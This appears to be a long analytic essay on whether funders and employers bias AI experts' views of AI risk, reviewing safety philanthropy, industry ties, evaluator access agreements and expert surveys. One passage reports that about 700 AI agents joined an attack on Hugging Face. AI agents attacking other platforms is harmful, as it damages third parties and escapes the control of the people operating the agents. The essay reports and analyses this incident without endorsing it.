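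Sismondo writes that "funding is rarely just funding" because drug companies and their contractors usually design, analyze and write up the trials they pay for. The medical figures therefore measure the combined effect of money and control. A foundation that gives a university lab a grant for AI safety research has much less control, so its effect may be smaller. The medical evidence applies more directly to research inside AI companies, which can decide what their staff publish.

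The second difference is the comparison group. Sismondo infers bias from the gap because there is no reason to think other funders skew medical results in any consistent direction. That isn't true of AI, where many of the largest funders outside the companies believe AI could cause a catastrophe. If papers they funded described AI as more dangerous than company-funded papers did, the gap would not show which side was biased.

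### Who pays for AI safety research

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder in the field "by far". The bulletin and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* give rough figures for the main sources of money:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder | Its AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025 |
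| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | $266 million to reduce AI risk since 2018, about two-thirds of it in the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Plans to give $1 billion in 2026, across all its causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee | $34 million in 2025, 86% of it for AI |

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, writes that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Longview must now be an exception, since at its pace in early 2026 it would move about $350 million in a year, while Coefficient Giving gave about $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Lewars makes a stronger case about his main concern, which is dependence. Many organizations have no other funder that could replace Coefficient Giving if it stopped funding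 them. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" An organization that asks this question may change its plans without any instruction from the funder. Lewars advises donors and runs his own fund, so he could gain if donors spread their money more widely, and he tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

Some of the donors also own stakes in AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Tallinn, like Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. Lewars expects AI fortunes to bring charities a windfall that could exceed $37 billion. If he is right, many safety researchers will soon depend on money whose value rises and falls with the companies they study.

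A lab can depend on several kinds of funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among the safety lab's main supporters for 2025. It also lists a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. It is hard to say whether this mix of funding would make FAR.AI's researchers more or less alarmed about AI risk.

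The results that would threaten a grant are also harder to identify than they seem. The safest finding for an applicant is a serious danger that the applicant's own work could reduce. If a researcher showed that an AI catastrophe was nearly impossible, most of these funders would have little reason to continue. More limited good news is less of a threat, because a researcher who finds that one model doesn't deceive its users can propose to test the next one. Very bad news can also threaten a grant, because a technical researcher who concludes that nobody can make advanced AI safe in time has argued against funding technical research.

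Funders also want different things. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, so his fund may welcome a paper that calls for a halt. The OpenAI Foundation has a reason not to welcome one, since a halt could shrink its endowment.

Researchers can at least disclose who funded their work. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of the risks that other publications describe, names Coefficient Giving as its funder and states that the funder had no role in the design, analysis or reporting. If that is true, Coefficient Giving did not have the kind of control that drug companies have over their trials. The paper also discloses that two authors work for a company that evaluates AI risks, and states that this did not influence the conclusions. This second statement is less reliable, because people are poor at noticing their own bias.

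### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks argued that donors had paid for Americans' distrust of AI and that it was not a natural reaction to the technology. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict rules or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, who by her count have spent over $1 billion on existential risk from AI. She calls the result a top-down movement. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

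The poll is weak evidence for his theory, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz has spent in each. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what these donors mainly talk about. If the donors had created the distrust, Americans would presumably worry more about extinction.

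Weiss-Blatt's map suggests that many AI safety organizations would not exist without a few rich people, but donors can decide which organizations survive without changing what anyone believes. The sum is also small compared with Anthropic's revenue of over $1 billion a week. But a donor's money goes further in a small field, so the safety donors could still have a large influence on research about extinction while having little on public opinion.

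A common reply to Sacks is that many safety researchers could earn more at AI companies. This must be true of many technical researchers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, cite a study in which 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry, where companies compete for them with better offers. It is less obviously true of people who write policy papers or organize conferences.

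The reply is good evidence that those researchers didn't enter the field to get rich, but not that funding has no effect on them afterwards. A researcher who turned down a large salary to work on AI safety still needs the next grant and has a sacrifice to justify. Many could also take a well-paid job on an AI company's safety team while still worrying about AI risk. One leader in the field thinks most AI safety fellowships already work as internship programs for AI companies. Anyone hoping for a job at Anthropic has a reason to soften their criticism of it, whoever pays for the fellowship.

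### How a worried field can form without pressure from funders

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They published the answers of the 59 AI safety leaders and thinkers who agreed to publication. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers between 5% and 95%. The question combined two outcomes that people can judge very differently. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was much more likely.

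Many of these people presumably depend on the funders described above, so a critic could take the 25% as a product of their money. But people who think that AI is dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe, and this alone could produce the same figure. Suppose that 10,000 people have the skills for AI safety research, and hold these (invented) views before they choose a job:

| Estimated risk | People | Share who enter the field | Number who enter |
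|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 3% | 90 |
| 25% | 800 | 15% | 120 |
| 50% | 200 | 50% | 100 |

The median estimate is 2% among all 10,000 people and 25% among the 340 who enter the field, although nobody has changed their mind. The real survey had further filters, since the organizers chose whom to invite and respondents had to agree to publication. The organizers warn that their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided these risks deserve attention.

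The example shows that selection could be enough to explain the result, but not that it is the whole explanation. The same 59 people might have said 15% if their jobs had never depended on grants. The survey also contains some evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that respondents exaggerate the danger to bring in research grants. They leaned slightly towards putting fewer of the community's resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research. But the areas at the top of the list included advocacy and policy, and people who work on those need grants too.

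*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can also influence conclusions without interfering in anyone's work, by choosing, from a diverse group of honest scientists, those whose methods tend to give answers it likes. In heart research, drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent because of the money.

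Funders can shape a field's conclusions by choosing which researchers to support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection", but a charitable foundation can do it just as easily. Suppose two equally good researchers apply to study AI, and the donor picks the one who finds a catastrophe plausible. Five years later, that researcher has published ten papers and the other has left the field. The grant hasn't biased either of them, but someone who counts the papers will overestimate how worried experts are.

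### Company money in AI research

Companies can influence research in some ways that donors can't, because they own the products and much of the data. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, companies can keep inconvenient internal research secret, refuse to share data with outsiders, or choose a study design that is unlikely to reveal harm.

One of their examples concerns standards of proof. Meta accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, a lenient threshold, when it studied Facebook's benefits for well-being. A later project by Meta and academic researchers tested for possible harms around the 2020 election and used a stricter method that corrects for the number of effects tested. People who stayed off the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less, and the corrected figure for this result was 0.076. The researchers treated it as not significant, though it would have passed the threshold in the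 well-being study. The stricter method is good practice when a study tests many effects at once, but a company can be strict about harms and lenient about benefits without breaking any rule.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Fewer than half of those articles disclosed the tie. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

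The 49% includes authors whose only tie was a paper written with a company employee, the most common type of tie, so it isn't the share of articles by people on a company's payroll. But the researchers probably missed many ties. When they checked journal editors' résumés, they found that public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

Articles with company ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms behave. This could be because companies want to shift the blame from their products to their users, or because critics of the platforms refuse to work with them. A similar study of AI research could test a prediction made in advance, such as that companies more often fund research on criminals who misuse AI than research on whether companies can control what they build.

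Company ties are common in AI research too. Bosten and Kleinberg's *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology, the field that produced chatbots. About 28% had an author who worked for a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. The field's main association does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences, though journals do. Gnewuch and Ruas studied funding instead of employment and found that big technology companies had paid for about 10% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. By their measure, 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

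These figures suggest that companies influence what AI researchers read, or that they are good at choosing whom to fund. They don't show that company funding leads researchers to conclude that AI is safer, because most of the papers are about making AI work better and neither study compared conclusions. The most relevant figure comes from earlier work that Gnewuch and Ruas cite, though it is also a count of ties. That work found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to big technology companies.

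*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out that five of the 17 authors had business affiliations that the article left out. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had cofounded AI and data companies such as Databricks and Together.ai.

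In October 2024, the article gained a note disclosing that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving only their personal views. Casper and colleagues object that the note still doesn't name the affiliations. They are right that readers should have had this information, because new AI rules might affect all of these companies. But 12 other people with no company role that Casper and colleagues identify signed the same article, so someone could believe its argument for reasons other than company interests.

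Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with very similar statements from past debates about tobacco and climate change. The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but people also ask for more evidence when there isn't enough. Their stronger objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that much of the evidence is inside the companies, so a government that waits for evidence before it regulates may never get it. They therefore want the first rules to make companies reveal more.

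Philosophers are also debating disclosure. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* describes an open letter, with over 150 signatories, that asks philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry. A philosopher funded by a grant from Coefficient Giving could have just as large a stake in the answer, but a rule about industry ties would not cover that grant.

### Evaluators who need access

Outside evaluators such as METR need access from AI companies, not just money. They test models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and they can do this much better with access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, which only the company can provide.

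In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

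The comparison with banks is limited because banks have to admit their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit theirs and could presumably stop. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Meta, which let selected academics study the 2020 election but required its approval for every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". An evaluator in this position has a reason to use mild language or avoid questions that might annoy its host.

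METR also has a reason to find problems, since funders and the public have little use for an evaluator that never does. Harsh findings don't always end its relationship with a company. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and three months later OpenAI signed the agreement with METR. This is encouraging, but the attack was too serious to hide. A better test would be whether the relationship survived a damaging discovery that nobody outside the company would otherwise have heard about.

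Researchers could check whether an evaluator writes milder reports on closed models than on open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without permission. The comparison would have to account for real differences in danger, because the strongest models are closed and safeguards are easier to remove from open ones.

### How to measure a funding effect

No published study seems to have measured whether funding changes researchers' estimates of AI risk. Cochrane's method would be hard to apply here because it needs many studies of nearly the same question with different sponsors. Research on AI catastrophe has few such groups of studies, and its sponsors rarely start out neutral.

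Grant decisions offer a better way to test whether funding changes researchers' views. A funder could ask every applicant for a risk estimate when they apply and again two years later. Applicants who barely won a grant should be much like those who barely missed one, so if the winners became more worried than the others, the money would be a likely reason. The study would have to keep following people who left the field. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a similar test for company money, comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company.

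Both designs would miss changes of opinion that happen before a person is funded or hired. Applicants who expect a funder to prefer people worried about AI may talk themselves into worrying before they apply, and someone who hopes for a job at an AI company may become less worried about it years before getting one.

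## Do AI experts' answers differ by employer?

If a job changes what people believe about AI, or if employers hire people who already agree with them, experts at AI companies should answer questions about AI differently from experts at universities and think tanks. The two groups give researchers similar answers about how fast AI will progress, but very different answers about whether companies will handle AI responsibly.

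### Four groups of experts and 408 comparisons

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey in which the same people answer new questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which began in June 2025. The people who completed at least one round include 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

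The panel's forecasts included how many work hours AI would assist in 2030 and how many ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress, the researchers compared every pair of expert groups. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, at which two groups with identical views would still appear to differ 5% of the time. Murphy and colleagues consider 7.8% close to what chance would produce, and say the result casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than other experts do.

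If no groups differed, we would expect about 20 of the 408 comparisons to be significant at the 5% level. How surprising 32 is depends on how closely the comparisons are related. If they were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time.

But the comparisons are not independent. Each group appears in three of the six pairs, so if the panel's computer scientists happened to be unusually cautious, they could differ from all three other groups at once. Each round also had only five or six questions, and most produced several forecasts, for different years and often with low, middle and high estimates for each. Someone who expects many driverless taxis in 2027 will probably expect many in 2030 too, so one accident of sampling can produce a cluster of significant results.

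If the results came in 68 blocks of six, with either all or none of the results in each block significant, the expected number of significant results would still be about 20, but the typical deviation would rise from about 4 to about 11, and 32 would not be unusual. That is an extreme case. The true amount of clustering is probably between that and complete independence, so the result is compatible with chance and also with a few real differences. Anyone with the data could learn more by shuffling the group labels among the experts thousands of times, keeping each person's answers together, and counting how often 32 or more significant results appeared.

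The comparisons could also miss differences that matter. With 76 people in each group, a test has a good chance of detecting a difference only if a randomly chosen industry expert would give a higher forecast than a randomly chosen computer scientist at least about 63% of the time. If the groups didn't differ, this would happen 50% of the time.

Only 20 of the 76 industry experts (26%) worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and so had the stake that people argue about most. If those 20 had given probabilities 20 percentage points higher than the academics did, and the other 56 had matched the academics, the industry average would have been only about 5 points higher than the academic average. Staff of leading AI labs were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this in their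 overall forecasts but not in their comparisons between groups.

The heads of AI companies expect faster progress than the panel. They had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average expert thought that only 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. Chief executives gain more than engineers when investors believe in fast progress, but they also see unreleased models that most of the panel do not.

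### Trust in companies

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, conducted in the second half of 2024. Pew found the experts by listing authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, ethics and policy as well as technical research. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities and 21% at private companies. Pew also asked a representative sample of American adults the same questions.

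| Answer | Public | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence that the US government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 56% | 48% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 55% | 63% |

University experts distrusted companies about as much as the public did, though they were much more optimistic about AI. Whatever makes experts optimistic about AI doesn't seem to make them trust the companies that build it, except when they work for one of those companies.

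With roughly 670 university experts and 210 company experts, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 7 or 8 points. The 21-point gap in trust is far too large to be due to chance, but the 8-point gaps on AI's overall impact and on government are borderline. McClain and colleagues describe the two groups' views on the government question as similar.

The question about government helps to interpret the one about companies. If company experts are more trusting in general, that might account for 8 of the 21 points, leaving 13 that are specific to companies. Company experts also called the government incompetent less often than academics did, which doesn't fit the theory that industry staff will say whatever helps to prevent regulation, because that criticism would help to prevent it.

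Several things could explain the remaining 13 points. Company experts may be loyal to their employers, or may have seen careful work that outsiders haven't. People who distrust companies may avoid working for them. Academics have stakes too, since they compete with companies for staff and computing power, and some take company money. The survey also can't isolate the effect of equity in an AI company, because a "private company" could be a bank that uses AI to detect fraud. Only 12% of the experts on Pew's list completed the survey, so the answers may not represent either group well.

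### Similar forecasts, different policies

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the future of the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

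The groups agreed closely about the next few years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The AI experts (the study's term for the company employees and policy researchers together) gave 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%. Every group's median forecast of annual economic growth to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%.

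Larger differences appeared when the researchers asked people to assume that by 2030 AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. In that scenario, the median forecasts for the middle of the century were:

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 45% | 40% |

The AI experts expected more growth than economists did, but a worse outcome for workers. People who believed AI was powerful would make this forecast, and people who wanted it to look powerful might too, but people who wanted it to look harmless would be unlikely to.

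Most of the published results combine the company employees with the policy researchers, whose stakes may bias them in opposite directions. If the employees had forecast 4% growth and the policy researchers 7%, the combined figure could have been about the same as if both had forecast 5.5%. The two groups are also so small that the study could detect only a large difference between them. Karger and colleagues found that forecasts differed much more within groups than between them, so knowing where someone works would help little in guessing their forecast.

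The groups' policy preferences differed more than their forecasts for 2030. Support for a federal job guarantee was 14% among economists, 35% among AI experts and 57% among the public. Among AI experts, 42% supported a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, which would fall largely on AI companies, compared with 31% of economists. The experts' higher support is the opposite of what we would expect if company employees answered out of self-interest, but the policy researchers may account for much of it.

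### Safety researchers stand apart

Neither LEAP's first three rounds nor the economic study asked mainly about danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did ask about it, in a survey of 111 academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average ratings included:

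| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry professionals were slightly more likely than academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but slightly more confident in the value of safety work. With so few industry respondents, either difference could be due to chance. Safety researchers were much more worried than either group.

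There were probably only seven safety researchers, since their average on each of the nine statements is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example). Even with so few people, the gap between them and the academics on catastrophic risk is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for the survey, so they may have had the same teachers and read the same things.

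In Field's survey, experts' answers differed far more by whether they work on safety than by whether they work at a university or in industry. Comparing safety researchers at AI companies with those at nonprofits would better test the effect of economic stakes, because the two groups do similar work but only one receives equity. Field, however, put all safety researchers in one category.

He himself attributes many experts' skepticism to unfamiliarity with the arguments. For example, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that advanced AI systems would pursue goals such as self-preservation whatever their main objective. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23 squared).

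*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the 2023 round of ESPAI, where researchers who had thought more about AI's risks seemed to give higher estimates of them. Thinking about the risks may make people worry, or worried people may spend more time thinking about them. To find out which, Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news story that didn't mention human-level AI or existential risk. People's views barely changed with any of the texts. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes worry, because only 87 people got that far and reading a short excerpt is very different from years of reading.

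### Does an employer affect trust more than forecasts?

Judging from LEAP and Pew, an employer may affect how much experts trust companies but not what they expect AI to do. Psychology gives some reason to believe this, because motivated reasoning needs room for interpretation, and "responsible" is much vaguer than "20% of ride-hailing trips".

However, the two surveys also differ in almost every other way. LEAP offers prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule and shows its experts historical figures for each question, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each round. Pew eventually offered a $25 gift card for completing its survey, and its questions on trust and overall impact have no correct answer to reward. The economic study also showed every group the same historical data. The groups all forecast growth of about 2.5% after reading that it is 2.4%, so their agreement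 may reflect the figure they were shown. Showing experts the data could hide differences that would appear if they answered from memory.

Pew's own results are a fairer test because the same people answered both questions in the same survey. The gap between university and company experts was larger on trust (21 points) than on AI's overall impact (8 points), which supports the conclusion. But whether AI's impact will be "positive" is partly a value judgment, so the survey doesn't cleanly compare trust with a factual forecast.

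Pew's question about companies also required industry experts to judge organizations like their own employers. If Pew had asked whether universities use AI responsibly, academics might have been more trusting. In that case, the 21-point gap would reflect loyalty to employers, which people can feel without owning shares. A survey could check this by asking both groups about universities, AI companies and an unrelated industry, such as drug companies.

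Even if employers don't affect experts' forecasts of progress, they could affect their forecasts of danger. Two experts could agree with LEAP's median expert that AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, but put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 50%. Equity gives people a reason to hope that progress will be fast and that it will be safe, and LEAP's comparisons test only whether the first hope affects forecasts. LEAP could test the second by asking for forecasts of measurable harms, such as deaths from AI-assisted attacks, and comparing the answers of leading AI companies' staff with everyone else's.

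### Why experts and the public disagree

The gap between experts and the public is much larger than most of the gaps among experts. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. The public was also more likely to think AI would cause major harm to humans (35% compared with 20%).

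LEAP asked a similar question in its eighth round, in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The public's figure is higher than in Pew's 2024 survey, but this doesn't show that Americans have become more positive about AI, because Pew recruited from randomly chosen addresses, while LEAP's public panel consists largely of people who had already taken part in demanding online research projects.

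People evidently don't need a career in AI to be optimistic about it. LEAP's superforecasters, who were chosen for their record in forecasting mostly geopolitical events and not for any work on AI, were more optimistic than the experts. This counts against the explanation that AI experts are optimistic because their careers depend on AI, though their careers could still add to their optimism. The similar optimism of Pew's two groups doesn't count against that explanation, because it would apply to academics as well as company staff.

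Experts also know more about AI, and some of their views about it are negative. In Pew's survey, 62% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and they were more pessimistic about lawyers' jobs too. An expert who only wanted AI to look good would have little reason to say so. But knowledge may not explain why the public expects slower progress on most of LEAP's questions. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress. This is only indirect evidence, because forecasting skill is different from knowledge of AI.

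A third explanation is that the public expects to bear the losses. In Pew's survey, 56% of the public and 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned about job losses. Judging AI's impact on a whole country requires weighing some people's gains against others' losses, and people may give more weight to losses they expect to share. People who agree on all the facts about AI could therefore still disagree about whether its impact is positive.

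The economic study fits this explanation best. The members of the public it surveyed forecast almost the same growth to 2030 as the economists did, yet were four times as likely to support a job guarantee. But economists may also have opposed the guarantee because they knew more about its likely side effects.

None of these explanations easily accounts for the difference between men and women in the same profession. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact, a gap more than three times as large as the one between company and university experts. The gender gap could also distort comparisons between employers. If women made up 25% of the university experts but only 15% of the company experts, the share expecting a positive impact would be almost 3 points lower among university experts, even if employers had no effect.

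### Following people from one job to another

The surveys above compare different people, so they can't separate the effect of a job from the effect of who chooses it. Researchers could do so by asking the same people before and after they change employer. Suppose they followed a group of university researchers for two years and recorded how many had little or no confidence in companies, with these invented results:

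| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at a university | 60% | 62% |
| Moved to an AI company | 50% | 41% |

The 10-point difference at the start is selection, because nobody had moved yet. The effect of the move is the change among those who moved, minus the change among those who stayed:

(41 − 50) − (62 − 60) = −11 points

This calculation assumes that the people who moved would otherwise have changed their minds in the same way as those who stayed. That assumption would be wrong if they moved because they were already coming to view AI companies more favorably. Several surveys before the move would show whether the two groups' opinions were already diverging.

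Pew, Field, and Karger and colleagues each report on a single survey, so they could not compare people who changed jobs with people who didn't. LEAP could, because it questions the same people repeatedly and records their employers when they join, but it has published comparisons only between other groups. Murphy and colleagues found only one other set of AI experts whom researchers had surveyed more than once, some respondents to the 2016 round of ESPAI whose earlier and later answers could be matched.

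LEAP may also be too small to detect whether changing jobs affects experts' answers. If 5% of its 263 experts outside industry moved into industry each year, that would be about 13 people. In its eighth round, LEAP repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where each level stands for a much more important technology than the one below. The average expert's answer had risen by 0.2 levels in nine months, and about three-quarters of participants had changed their answers by no more than one level. With that much variation, data from 13 people would reveal an effect of changing jobs only if it were about 0.7 levels or more.

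Students would be a better group to follow. About 400 of Pew's experts were students in 2024, and many must since have taken jobs at universities or companies. If Pew could contact them again, it could compare their new answers with the ones they gave before they had an employer to defend. Following people as they join AI companies would also be more informative than following them as they leave, because the mock-trial experiments suggest that a habit of arguing one side can persist after the role ends.

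A new job changes a person's colleagues and information as well as their finances. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would need people whose stake changes while their job stays the same. Vesting dates offer one possible test, because they depend mainly on when someone was hired. An employee whose shares vest on Friday knows no more about AI than they did on Thursday, but can now leave or speak out without losing those shares. If employees became more critical just after vesting, they had probably been holding back. Sincere motivated reasoning would be harder to detect this way, because employees who keep their vested shares still want the company to do well.

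Selling the shares would remove that motive, but employees choose whether to sell, and those who worry most about AI may sell first. OpenAI's share sale in October 2025 offered a way around this problem, because only people who had held their shares for at least two years could take part. Employees who had held theirs for 25 months were probably much like those at 23 months, except that they could turn millions of dollars of shares into cash. An anonymous survey of both groups before and after the sale could have measured how access to that money affected their answers, whether or not they sold.

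Windfalls from a rising share price are harder to interpret. A company's shares may jump because it has released a much better model, which is also new evidence about how powerful and dangerous AI is. Employees who then change their minds about AI risk might be responding to the model rather than to their new wealth.

Researchers can avoid this problem by handing out the shares themselves. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before Israel's 2015 election and encouraged them to trade for several weeks. Those voters became more likely to support parties that favored the peace process. The assets didn't give them a direct financial reason to vote that way, but the voters did become more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

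Researchers could test AI experts the same way by giving some of them a few hundred dollars' worth of shares in Google or Meta, giving others the same amount in a fund that holds no AI companies, and asking both groups about AI's dangers several months later. Many AI company employees own far more equity than that, so finding no effect would not show that those employees are unbiased. If a few hundred dollars did change experts' answers, there would be good reason to worry about the effect of holdings worth millions.

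## Can the people who run a survey tilt its result?

The people who write and pay for a survey can have a stake in its result, as can the people who answer it. Two large surveys of AI researchers, less than a year apart, produced opposite headlines about human extinction. Each team made choices that favored its own headline, though the two surveys' results don't conflict.

### Two surveys of the same field

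Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, ran the 2023 round of ESPAI that October. It emailed everyone it could find who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Newspapers reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

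The following summer, a team at University College London asked AI researchers in a survey, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Only 3.4% of the answers were categorized as existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, summed up the result in the headline *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which continues "Our survey suggests not".

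| | ESPAI 2023 | University College London |
|---|---|---|
| When | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Whom the team invited | Authors at six leading AI venues | Authors of AI preprints since 2020, including people from other fields |
| Responses | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4%) |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Main question about the worst outcomes | How likely are they? | What one thing worries you most? |
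| Result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 3.4% named existential risk |

AI Impacts has published newer ESPAI results, from the 2024 round, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Researchers may have become more worried since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

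### Why both results can be true

A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, as ESPAI's respondents seem to have done. When AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them about 11 possible problems, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem on the list. The London team also gave its respondents a list of possible harms, and 77% ticked misinformation and fake news (Tech Brew, 2025). Both surveys found far more optimists than pessimists. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and in London 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

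Answers to the London question also depend on what people mean by "worry". Suppose two researchers agree that AI has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people and is almost certain to spread misinformation. The first multiplies 5% by 8 billion, gets 400 million expected deaths, and names extinction. The second names misinformation because it is more likely. They hold the same beliefs about AI, but the London survey would put them in different categories.

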